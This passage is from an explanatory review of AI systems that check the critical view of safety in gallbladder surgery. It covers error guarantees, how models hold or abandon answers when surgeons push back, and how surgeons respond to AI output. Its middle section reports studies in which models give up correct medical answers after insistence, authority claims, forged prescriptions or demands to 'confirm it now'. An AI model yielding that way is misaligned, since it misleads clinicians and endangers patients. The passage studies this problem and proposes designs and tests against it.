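Its confirmations were also no more trustworthy. Even counting early confirmations as right, eight of the 15 were right (53%), compared with 29 of 54 (54%) under the standard rule. Both rules limit the share of insufficient videos that they confirm, but not the share of confirmations that are wrong, which also depends on how common complete views are. Only 21% of the videos in this test set were sufficient, so even a low error rate among the many insufficient videos produced about as many false confirmations as true ones. Xiang and colleagues tried to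 limit the share of wrong confirmations directly, but found no cut-off that could guarantee a limit of even 30%.

A refusal from the certified rule carries almost no information. The rule withheld confirmation from 285 videos, and 231 of them (81%) were insufficient. But 79% of all the test videos were insufficient, so a surgeon who assumed that any given video was insufficient would have been right nearly as often without the AI. Refusals from the standard rule were a little more informative, since 87% of the videos it refused to confirm were insufficient.

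Under the cost rule, never confirming would have been better than following the certified rule, unless F is less than about 1.14 times W. An AI that never confirmed anything would have made 62 needless withholdings, for a total of 62W. The certified rule produced seven false confirmations and 54 needless withholdings, for a total of 7F + 54W. If F is twenty times W, the certified rule's total is more than three times that of never confirming, and the standard rule's total is more than eight times as high.

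The AI's confirmations would be more reliable in a hospital where surgeons usually complete the dissection. If the certified rule had the same error rates in Tel Aviv, where the experts found the critical view in 74% of operations, about 93% of its confirmations would be right. That is short of 95%, but it would be enough if F were no more than about 12 times W. The same confirmation can be nearly worthless in one hospital and fairly reliable in another, so a hospital needs to know how often its own surgeons achieve the view before it can interpret the AI's answer.

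The test was too small to prove that the rule stays within its certified error limit. The rule made two errors in 39 disputed cases, so the true error rate could be as high as 15%. Xiang and colleagues had expected 58 disputed cases. With only 39, they probably could not have detected a true error rate as high as 20%. Among insufficient videos from one maker's equipment, the rule falsely confirmed five of 36, or 14%.

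A larger check on the training videos is more encouraging. Xiang and colleagues left out each equipment maker or country in turn, set the cut-off on the remaining videos and tested the rule on the group left out. The certified rule falsely confirmed 5% of disputed cases, compared with 21% for the standard rule. These figures count some cases twice because a video belongs to both a maker and a country.

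A less strict version, which applies conformal calibration to each group separately, also does well. The limit then holds in every group on average, but without the 90% confidence. On the test videos, this version also confirmed only two disputed cases, but it confirmed 18% of the sufficient videos on time. However, any particular cut-off set this way may break a limit by chance. When Xiang and colleagues repeated the calibration on resampled training data, this version broke at least one limit in 32% of the repeats, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule.

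Many of the sufficient videos left unconfirmed are missed because of the recogniser's errors. It scored a sufficient video above a disputed one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the fitted model, an ideal recogniser would manage 87% and could confirm about two thirds of sufficient videos while staying within the limit on confirming disputed ones. The two-thirds estimate is imprecise, since three votes per video are compatible with anything from 39% to 81% in the test set. The recogniser was also weaker than the best entries in the SAGES challenge. With the limit in place, the model predicts that a less noisy recogniser will confirm more of the complete views without confirming more disputed ones.

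### Does the rule punish agreement with a reasonable minority?

A surgeon might object that a qualified expert accepted each disputed case. If the AI sides with that expert, it has not obviously made a mistake, and a different panel might have agreed with it. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) notes that disagreement between clinical raters may reflect real ambiguity or may mean that only some of them caught a hazard.

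Xiang and colleagues accept that disagreement does not in itself make the anatomy more dangerous. They reply first that a false confirmation is one an independent panel would overturn, which is how a reviewer would judge it. They also point out that all eight disputed cases the standard rule confirmed had a serious gap. By majority vote, five did not meet the two-structure condition and three did not have a cleared triangle.

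Their fitted model estimates that in 77% of disputed cases, fewer than half of the expert pool would agree with the minority expert that the view is acceptable, although the votes alone are compatible with anything from 38% to 100%. With a recogniser about as accurate as theirs, most of the pool would reject 56% of the disputed cases that the standard rule confirms, compared with 23% for an ideal recogniser.

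The objection therefore becomes stronger as recognisers improve. When today's models give a false confirmation in a disputed case, they are more often than not wrong by the wider profession's standard as well. If the recogniser were ideal, most experts would usually agree with the AI, and the video would count as insufficient only because of who happened to be on the panel. Xiang and colleagues' heading for their second theorem, "more accurate, less safe", is too strong for an ideal recogniser.

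But there is a case for withholding even if the minority is right. A fresh panel would reject 39% of these confirmed cases, even with the ideal recogniser. The probability p that a panel would accept the view is therefore about 0.6, well below the 0.95 needed when the harm of a false confirmation (F) is twenty times that of a needless withholding (W). A p of 0.6 would justify confirming only if F were no more than about 1.5 times W. The best remaining argument for confirming is that F may be smaller in disputed cases, since a view that one expert accepts may be only slightly incomplete. No dataset of critical views records bile duct injuries, so nobody can check this. Until someone can, "cannot tell" is the more accurate answer when experts would probably disagree.

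### Where the guarantee stops

The mathematical guarantee assumes that past and future videos are independent draws from the same source, and the SAGES videos do not fully meet this assumption. Sufficient videos made up 29% of the training set but 21% of the test set. Videos from one hospital also share surgeons and equipment, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated operations. Reinke and colleagues showed with other surgical videos that ignoring such links can greatly understate a model's uncertainty. Xiang and colleagues avoid the largest part of this problem by counting each video once instead of counting frames. The plausible range for the standard rule's error rate on disputed test cases included the promised 10% both when they treated the videos as unrelated (9% to 37%) and when they allowed for similarities within countries (7% to 33%).

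Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would apply to groups of operations, not to an individual patient. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) makes this point about conformal methods in general, and argues that a program's confidence should also depend on how much each video shows. Certified confirmation has no such check. The challenge organisers excluded videos without a continuous clear view, so its limits have not been tested with smoke or heavy bleeding.

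The guarantee also covers only the 90 seconds before the first clip. Within that window the system can check every second without extra risk, because Xiang and colleagues set the cut-off using the highest score in the whole window. With the same cut-off, a system that watched a 20-minute dissection would probably make more false confirmations than the guarantee allows, because an incomplete dissection would have more chances to reach a high score by accident. Xiang and colleagues instead imagine checking, when the surgeon is about to use the clip applier, whether the system has confirmed the view in the last 90 seconds. Continuous monitoring would require recalibrating the cut-off on videos of matching length.

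They do not think the system is ready to help surgeons make decisions. They call the 10% limit lax for a check before clipping, and note that rare confirmations add little for a surgeon who must establish the view anyway. Frequent refusals could also cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings.

### Naming the missing condition

A refusal would be more useful if it identified the problem. Xiang and colleagues' system tracks each condition separately and can raise an alert, such as "cystic plate not yet demonstrated", if that condition's score stays below a cut-off throughout the window. They set the cut-offs so that, among videos where a condition is met, no more than 10% should trigger a false alert for it.

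On the test videos, the main model raised false alerts in 6–9% of the videos where a condition was present and caught 43–57% of the missing conditions. An alert was therefore at least five times as likely when the condition was missing as when it was present. The certified rule was only 1.1 times as likely to give its general refusal for an insufficient video as for a sufficient one. The alerts are the most useful part of the system for a surgeon deciding where to dissect next.

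They also partly separate the two kinds of withholding. If the AI raises an alert, it has some evidence for "not met". If it neither confirms the view nor raises an alert, the closest answer is "cannot tell".

A surgeon might mistake the alerts for a complete list. The model flagged every missing condition in only 15% of disputed cases, so a surgeon who fixed everything it flagged could still clip without the critical view.

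## Does an AI hold its answer when a surgeon insists?

Suppose the AI answers "not met" and the surgeon disagrees. The surgeon might turn the gallbladder over to show the back of the triangle, which gives the AI something new to judge, or might just say that the view is fine. If the AI changes its answer in both cases, its confirmation adds nothing to the surgeon's own opinion.

### New evidence and insistence

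*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can change its answer. The first is yielding, where the model drops a correct answer because a user objects without offering new information. AI researchers usually call this sycophancy. The second is correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

These definitions require the correct answer, which nobody in the operating room has. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) instead propose judging a revision by the support available at the time, even if the new answer later proves wrong. By this standard, an AI that switches to "met" because the surgeon insisted has given in, even if an expert panel would have accepted the view.

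For the critical view, the standard gives fairly clear results:

| What the surgeon does | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| Dissects further, or shows the triangle from behind | Judge the view again |
| Takes an X-ray that shows the ducts | Keep its answer on the critical view, since an X-ray does not clear the triangle, but acknowledge that cutting may now be reasonable |
| Says that the view is complete | Change its estimate very little |
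| Says so again, or mentions seniority | Change nothing |

The third row follows from the Tel Aviv reports, which included a claim of a complete view almost as often when the view was missing as when it was there. If an AI had put the chance of a complete view at 50%, a claim no more reliable than those would justify raising that estimate only to 54%, and repeating the claim would not justify raising it further.

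### Showing the view until the AI agrees

A video recogniser takes in only images, so a surgeon's rank and tone don't affect its score. But the surgeon controls the camera view and can keep showing the same dissection until the score crosses the cut-off. Scores change with the light, the angle and the pull on the gallbladder, so an unfinished dissection may eventually pass. Xiang and colleagues' error limit covers a single 90-second window, so it would not hold over repeated attempts.

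The Tel Aviv results show how much this could matter. The platform there confirmed 70% of the complete views and 14% of the incomplete ones, and 74% of all views were complete. Suppose that a surgeon shows the same dissection several times, and that the AI's errors on each look are independent:

| The first "met" comes on the | Chance that the view is complete |
|---|---|
| First look | 94% |
| Second look | 84% |
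| Third look | 64% |
| Fourth look | 39% |

If the AI refuses twice and confirms on the third look, the two refusals outweigh the confirmation, and the surgeon has less reason for confidence than before asking. A surgeon who remembers only the last answer would treat it as a 94% confirmation. In practice, a recogniser will often repeat its mistakes on the same anatomy, so the confidence that is justified probably falls more slowly with each refusal.

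A designer could address this by having the system count its looks and refusals. It could display "met on the third look, after two refusals" and reset the count only after further dissection or a new angle. Looks that ended in "cannot tell" because of smoke should not count against the surgeon.

### Talking a conversational assistant round

An assistant that answers questions in words receives both the surgeon's remarks and the video, and either could change its answer. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (2026) describes an architecture for such an assistant, and Li and colleagues' SurgTEMP already answers questions about the critical view.

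No published study has tested whether a surgical AI keeps its answer about the critical view of safety when a surgeon insists. In the closest experiments, researchers used scripted messages to pressure models to abandon correct answers about other medical images and records.

*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of seven kinds of pressure on 16 models, using 4,995 multiple-choice questions about pathology images and scans. When a model answered correctly, the researchers asked it to reconsider without adding any medical evidence. In one message, a "senior expert" warned of a serious diagnostic error. Others mentioned an anxious family, possible flaws in the image, or other doctors who had agreed on a different option.

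On average, the models changed 55% of their correct answers. GPT-4o changed the fewest, at 36%, and MedDR, a specialist medical model, changed the most, at 75%. The type of message made little difference. The models changed 60% of their correct answers after the expert's rebuke, the most effective message, and 54% after the least effective one.

These rates are too high to be typical. Xu and colleagues built the test from questions on which pressure had already changed a model's answer, and all 16 models are now old. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not explain themselves or say they were unsure. The comparison between messages is more useful, and it suggests that claiming expertise adds little to the effect of simply objecting.

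Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found in *Talked Out of the Truth* that a claim of authority can sway a model less than a bare assertion. They tested five models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 462 questions covered clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, and the results include only those a model answered correctly without pressure. When the user flatly stated a wrong answer alongside the question, the models adopted it 58% of the time. The rate was 45% when the user claimed authority, 40% when the user said that others agreed, and 24% when the user stressed their certainty. Flat statements and claims of authority remained the two strongest forms when the researchers reworded the messages.

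A possible explanation is that a model treats "the answer is yes" as information about the image, but "I am certain" as information about the speaker. An experiment by Shapira and colleagues gives this some support. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and a user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. If that effect had come mainly from a tendency to please the user, it should have been smaller when the user could not see the answer. A surgeon could therefore sway a model without invoking authority, because a passing remark such as "That's the critical view" is the kind of statement that moved these models most.

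The pathology questions are the closest to a CVS check because each has a yes-or-no answer about what a tissue image shows. The models also yielded most often on these questions. In their written reasoning, they yielded in 64% of cases when the claim came with the question and in 71% when it came after the model had answered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 76% and 96%.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether correct reasoning keeps a model from changing its answer under pressure. They took questions on which a model had yielded to all five forms of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had given earlier, and had it answer again. This restored the correct answer to 79% of the mathematical questions but only 31% of the pathology questions, where models shown images of tissue often still gave the user's answer.

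### False evidence and a demand to confirm

A surgeon could also support a claim with something that looks like evidence but isn't, such as a still image from a different moment or a colleague's note. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues tested this with a crude forged prescription. Four small open models answered 400 yes-or-no questions about scans. When a model's first answer was correct, a scripted user argued against it for up to ten turns. In half of these conversations, the user also presented a prescription that gave the opposite answer as its diagnosis.

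In the main setting, where the models had no indication that the documents were synthetic, they abandoned 80% of their correct answers. Across 19,200 conversations, about two thirds of the reversals came after the first objection, and nearly all came within three objections.

The forgery did not always help the user. When the user simply insisted, it raised the reversal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46% to 90%. But when the user cited specialists, it lowered the rate of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 78% to 51%, perhaps because it prompted the model to look at the scan again.

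Models could also recognise that the document proved nothing and still adopt its answer. In 915 conversations in the main setting, a model rejected the prescription and at first kept its correct answer, but in 40% of these it later changed its answer. A CVS assistant might tell a surgeon that an earlier image proves nothing and then confirm the view anyway. Anyone testing such an assistant has to score its final answer as well as its explanation.

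A surgeon might be able to change an AI's answer without producing any document. When Shapira and colleagues had a user report what a lookup tool had returned, most models changed their answers nearly as much as when they received the result directly from the tool. An assistant told that "the X-ray was clear" should therefore ask for the image before relying on that claim.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) used the wording closest to a surgeon's demand for confirmation. The questions were about facts in written patient records, such as which hospital service was treating the patient. The user contradicted the model in five increasingly forceful messages. In the last, the user claimed that a named doctor had verified the false information, and ended with "Withdraw your disagreement and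 confirm it now."

In the conversations designed to test yielding, 11 of the 18 unmodified models gave in to this last message on all ten records. The other seven, which included the largest open models and all four commercial ones, held their answer on at least eight of the ten.

### How the newest models did

The newest models in Tripathi and colleagues' study did very well. Claude Sonnet 5 held its answer throughout, while Claude Opus 5 gave in once and GPT-5.6 Sol three times, always at the last message. But the study used only ten records for each type of conversation, and a perfect score on ten records is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%. The answer was also written in the record, so the model only had to keep reading it correctly.

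The same models did worse when the evidence left more room for doubt. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. In each case, a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three messages without adding any symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% for all nine models.

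On difficult exam questions, Shapira and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%. Some of these changes were corrections, because the models had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and on those the user suggested the right answer.

Sonnet 5's results therefore ranged from perfect to poor, probably because the evidence settled the question more clearly in some tests than in others. Judging a half-cleared triangle is more like making an uncertain diagnosis than reading a line in a patient record, so a hospital should not rely much on the record test for reassurance. Some of these models already have successors, which may behave differently.

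Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will hold its answer either. In Xu and colleagues' test, specialist medical models changed 71% of their correct answers, compared with 44% for commercial models. But Manoranjan and colleagues found that, when given plausible wrong diagnoses, the medical model MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations, compared with 79% for the general model it was built from. Their comparison is more informative because the two models differ mainly in their medical training.

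A model can also give way without adopting the user's answer. When the patient in Manoranjan and colleagues' study disagreed without naming an alternative, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on conversations in which a patient pushes for unsafe advice. After the patient said that friends and family disagreed with the model, 46% of the replies took no clear position.

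A CVS assistant can also easily yield to the surgeon by changing its answer from "not met" to "cannot tell" when the video has not changed. That change could lead the surgeon to clean the lens when the triangle needs more dissection.

### Resistance and stubbornness

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to give in. Joy and Farhan found that such an instruction reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies. With it, the models typically gave in later in the conversation, but 78% of conversations still contained at least one unsafe reply.

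Developers can also train a model to keep its answer under pressure, but it may then ignore good evidence. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, this training cut yielding by 33 percentage points on a fact-checking task. It also lowered by about 50 points the share of wrong answers that the model corrected when shown evidence. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept good evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

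*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned not to yield accepted only 27–47% of valid corrections. That figure overstates the harm because the user suggested the correct answer without evidence and admitted to being unsure, so a careful model would have had little reason to accept it. Ma and colleagues' result is stronger because their models rejected actual evidence.

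The newest models show a similar trade-off. Opus 5 resisted users much better than Sonnet 5, but it accepted only 27% of suggestions from sources that Shapira and colleagues described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 accepted 98%. In surgery, a model that firm might still answer "not met" after the surgeon had turned the gallbladder over and shown a completed dissection.

Some researchers instead adjust the model's internal activity while it answers, a method called steering. Tripathi and colleagues trained detectors to recognise pressure and false claims, and the system then adjusted parts of the model to favour answers that matched the record. In 600 test conversations, steering made a small medical model hold out longer in 551 and give in sooner in 12. The steered model rarely refused to fix its own mistakes when asked to check the record again, but this was a fairly easy test because the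 correct answer was already in the record and the user supplied nothing new.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had a less encouraging result. Steering stopped one small model from abandoning correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell from 14% to 1.5%. Lee tested this without letting the model reason before answering. A separate experiment varied how much room the same model had to reason when the user asked "Are you sure?" It corrected 12% of its wrong answers with a limit of 96 tokens (short pieces of text), and 43% with a limit of 1,024. The share of correct answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8% to 14%. A spoken assistant needs to be brief in the operating room, but it could reason silently before it speaks.

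Whether a surgeon's objection makes the AI more accurate overall depends on how often the AI was right to begin with. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the objection, k the share of those that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Lee shows that accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k,

so objections help when a is below c / (c + k).

Surgeons will object mostly to refusals, and in Tel Aviv about half of the AI's refusals were right (62 of 125). If a CVS assistant responded to objections as Lee's model did when given room to reason, it would correct about 27 needless refusals and reverse about eight correct ones. Each reversed refusal becomes a false confirmation, which does harm F, while each corrected one avoids W, the harm of a needless withholding. The objections therefore do net harm if F is more than about 3.2 times W, even though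 they correct more refusals than they wrongly reverse. If F is twenty times W, they do net harm once the assistant abandons more than about 2% of its correct refusals. Lee's rates come from general-knowledge questions, so this calculation illustrates the method but doesn't predict how a surgical assistant would perform.

### Separating the surgeon's words from the verdict

A good remedy has to reduce the effect of pressure without reducing the effect of evidence. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to do this directly in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*. Their system prompts the model to quote the parts of a message that are pressure and the parts that are information, then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information.

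With the new tuning method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user's pressure 6% of the time, compared with 31% under the best existing method. It also used the supplied information slightly more often (60% against 58%), so greater resistance to pressure need not make a model ignore the information it is given. However, the test counted an answer as right whenever it followed the supplied text, even if the researchers had made that text false. A system tuned this way might resist an insistent surgeon but still rely on a wrong X-ray report.

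Xu and colleagues prompted the models to summarise the medical facts, leave out any pressure, and answer from that summary. Across the models, this restored about 41% of the answers that had changed under pressure, but only about 20% when the pressure came from an expert. Sometimes the pressure had distorted the summary itself.

For the critical view, a more reliable design would keep the surgeon's words away from the part of the system that makes the judgment. A recogniser would judge the video, and its answer would go straight to the screen. The language model could explain the answer or suggest a better angle, but could not change the answer. If the surgeon said "look behind the duct", the system would check that area and judge what the video showed.

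If a vision-language model has to make the judgment, it should receive the same neutral question every time, because the wording can influence the answer. *SurgCheck* (2026) tests this by removing the names of structures from questions about surgical images. It concludes that a model can score well on such questions without properly using the image.

One drawback of this separation is that a surgeon who knows the apparent third structure is a fold of tissue could not change the verdict by explaining this. The surgeon would have to show it by moving the tissue or dissecting further, which seems a reasonable demand for a check of what is visible. The design also does not address repeated presentation, so the system would still need to count its refusals.

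### What developers ask of their models

Developers of general-purpose models publish documents describing how they want the models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. It rules out even white lies and discourages deliberately vague answers, though Claude may openly decline to answer. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to change their stance solely to agree with a user. OpenAI has since revised the document.

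Under either standard, an assistant that judges the triangle uncleared should not confirm the view just because the surgeon demands it. It could say "I can't confirm that from this view" and explain what is missing. Switching its answer to "cannot tell" would also be dishonest if the assistant could tell.

The documents describe developers' aims, which their models do not always meet in tests. The documents also address only part of the problem. If a model gives a surgeon's claim too much weight, it may conclude that the view is complete. A rule against lying would not stop it from then confirming the view, because the answer would match its conclusion. A hospital therefore needs results from tests of the product it plans to use, run with the vendor's added instructions in place.

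### How to test a CVS assistant

You and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the critical view, but did not argue with them. An experiment on yielding could start from the SAGES challenge videos. It would need complete, clearly incomplete and disputed views, along with videos that nobody could judge because of smoke or blood. Each assistant would first see a clip with part of the recording held back, and give one of the three answers. The researchers would then continue in one of several ways, chosen at random:

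- ask the assistant to look again, without disagreeing;
- state that the view is complete;
- say the same as a senior surgeon, and demand that the assistant withdraw its objection and confirm;
- report a clear X-ray without showing it;
- replay the same clip several times;
- show the part of the recording held back, which in some cases completes the view and in others does not.

The neutral request would show how often the assistant changes its answer for no reason, so the researchers could subtract that rate from the rate under pressure. In the last condition, a good assistant would change its answer only when the new footage justified it. One that said "met" after any new footage would be responding to the surgeon's effort instead of the anatomy. The researchers should count changes to "cannot tell" separately, and report how often the assistant yields to pressure alongside how often it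 revises its answer with justification.

The experiment would have to be larger than the test on patient records. Showing that an assistant abandons fewer than 2% of its correct refusals would require at least 183 such refusals, with none abandoned. The SAGES test set has 238 incomplete views, which might be just enough if the assistant refused most of them at first.

A second stage could have surgeons speak in their own words during a simulated operation. Scripted messages may be blunter than real ones, and a surgeon who is tired or behind schedule may find arguments that no researcher thought of. Testing with speech also matters because *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) found substantial yielding in models that take in audio. The researchers could also compare an assistant that makes its own judgment with one that can only report a recogniser's answer, to measure how much this restriction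 protects against pressure and how many valid corrections it blocks.

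## How do surgeons act on a yes, a no or an "uncertain"?

An AI that sticks to its answer under pressure protects patients only if the surgeon responds well to it. The surgeon has to notice when a confirmation is wrong, take a refusal seriously even after many needless ones, and know what to do when the AI is uncertain. Most of the evidence on how doctors respond comes from experiments with images and recordings, many of them outside surgery.

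### Accepting a wrong yes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested surgeons for it in a 2026 paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*, which the surgical newsletter STITCHES summarized in *The surgeon in the loop* (2026). According to the summary, 19 surgeons took part in an experiment using 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with mock AI overlays that suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted 77% of the correct suggestions and 43 of the 71 wrong ones (61%).

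The surgeons made the right choice 65.4% of the time overall, which implies about 160 correct suggestions. Someone who accepted every overlay would therefore have been right about 69% of the time. By checking, the surgeons avoided 28 wrong suggestions but rejected about 37 correct ones. Their checking was a weak safeguard, though it may still have been worthwhile because a cut in the wrong place does far more harm than ignoring good advice.

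Mock overlays let researchers include many more errors than a few real operations would produce, without putting a patient at risk. With still frames, however, surgeons could not move the tissue or look from another side, as they normally would when in doubt. That may have made the wrong suggestions harder to spot. The surgeons also had no patient to worry about and no long experience of how reliable the system was. About three in ten suggestions were wrong, and surgeons might check a more reliable AI less carefully. The experiment shows that surgeons can miss bad advice, but 61% is not an estimate of how often they would do so in an operation.

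A false confirmation of the critical view could be harder to catch than a badly placed incision line. The line may conflict with the surgeon's own plan, but surgeons will usually ask for confirmation when they already think they have finished dissecting, so a false "yes" agrees with what they believe.

Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

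These acceptance rates include cases in which the doctor would have made the same mistake without the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) used a narrower measure, the rate at which experts changed a correct first judgment after wrong AI advice. The 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI, and the rate was 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

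The narrower measure is more relevant to a CVS check, because a false confirmation does the most harm when it leads a surgeon who was inclined to keep dissecting to stop before the view is complete. To measure this, researchers would have to ask surgeons what they intend to do, then show them the AI's answer.

Making up their own minds first, as the pause before clipping encourages surgeons to do, may not protect them from an AI's errors. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Those who had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall, and they did worse than the others (52% against 65%) in the last stage, which also paired sounds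 with mismatched images.

By that stage the AI was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by overruling it. They did so more than half the time, but only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked. Hospitals therefore should not rely on surgeons to report that a recogniser has begun to fail, for example, after a change of camera. Regularly comparing its output with expert review is more likely to reveal the problem.

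*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' organisation SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively accept incorrect AI recommendations. Interviews for *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room* also identified over-reliance as a barrier to adoption. But knowing about the risk may not be enough to avoid it. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports that confident AI suggestions still swayed a group of 44 physicians after 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors.

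*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that automation bias can also lead people to fail to act because the system has raised no alert. If a CVS assistant gives an alert only when it detects a problem, a surgeon could take no alert as a yes, even when smoke has prevented the assistant from assessing the view. Explicitly reporting "cannot tell" in such cases avoids this confusion.

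AI advice can still help on balance. The pathologists in Aubreville's study did better with the AI than without it, despite the errors it introduced. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of gallbladder surgery, trainee surgeons with AI guidance chose safer places to begin dissecting than those without it.

### A no in almost every operation

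Frequent refusals could lead to alarm fatigue, which is already a problem with hospital monitors and prescribing software. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units for a month. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts in prescribing software.

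A CVS check would give far fewer warnings than a bedside monitor. Fried and colleagues recorded 279 operations in nine months at two departments in Tel Aviv, or about seven a week. The table gives estimates of how many of those seven would end without a confirmation. They assume that 74% of views are complete, as the experts found in Tel Aviv, and that the two rules Xiang and colleagues tested would make errors at the same rates as on the SAGES videos.

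| Check | Refusals per week | Refusals of a complete view |
|---|---|---|
| One that always matched the experts | 1.8 | 0 |
| The Tel Aviv platform | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Standard rule | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Certified confirmation | 6.4 | 4.6 |

If complete views were as rare as in the SAGES test videos, many weeks would pass without a single confirmation from the certified rule.

Six or seven refusals a week, shared among several surgeons, will not overwhelm anyone, but they are too predictable. The 46 surgeons in Tel Aviv averaged six operations each in nine months. Under certified confirmation, even with Tel Aviv's high share of complete views, the average surgeon would wait more than a year for a confirmation. By then, most surgeons would have learned to expect a no whatever they did, and would have little reason to look again after getting one.

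The estimate also assumes one answer per operation, given when the surgeon is about to clip. A "not yet" message displayed throughout the dissection would be accurate for most of that time, but surgeons already know they haven't finished. It might also distract them. Fried told a surgical meeting that the Tel Aviv platform generally keeps its annotations off the surgeon's monitor for this reason.

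*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* provides a hint of such distraction. In this randomised study, surgeons watched recordings of bowel operations with or without AI overlays. On one video, surgeons certified in keyhole surgery recognised the injury less often with the overlay (70%) than without it (85%). The difference could be due to chance, and surgeons without the certificate did better with the overlay.

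According to the same study, becoming suspicious and looking more closely during real surgery can be good practice even if nothing turns out to be wrong. A needless refusal may still reveal something if it prompts the surgeon to turn the gallbladder over for ten seconds. Surgeons are more likely to keep responding to refusals if the first step is quick and safe.

### Four ways to show uncertainty

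Suppose that blood covers the cystic plate while the other two conditions look met. The AI could show its uncertainty in several ways:

| Display | Example | What the surgeon still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "CVS 55%" | Which condition is in doubt, and why |
| Colour | An amber light | Which condition is in doubt, why, and how serious the doubt is |
| Named condition | "Cystic plate not confirmed" | Whether to dissect further or clear the view |
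| "Cannot assess", with a reason | "Cannot assess cystic plate: blood in view" | Whether the plate is exposed, which the AI does not know either |

A probability can mislead, even though it looks like the most informative answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a figure with two decimal places may seem more certain than the data justify. A recogniser's score would also need careful calibration before "55%" meant a 55% chance of being correct.

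Even an accurate confidence figure may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. That could easily happen with the critical view, since blood that hides the plate from a recogniser also hides it from the surgeon. Unlike someone judging a fixed image, though, the surgeon can get a better view by rinsing the blood away. A display prompts the surgeon to do this if it gives the reason for the uncertainty rather than just a percentage.

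In another study described in the same review, hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy did not improve. A vague message such as "the view may be incomplete" could have the same effect on surgeons.

Surgeons can read colours quickly while holding instruments, but each colour needs a clear definition. If amber can mean either "probably unfinished" or "the lens is dirty", the surgeon can't tell whether the checkpoint is unmet or the AI is unable to assess it. Green is riskier, because a surgeon may read it as permission to cut.

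It is less clear that longer explanations help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. The AI's level of certainty affected their confidence only slightly, with an average of 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

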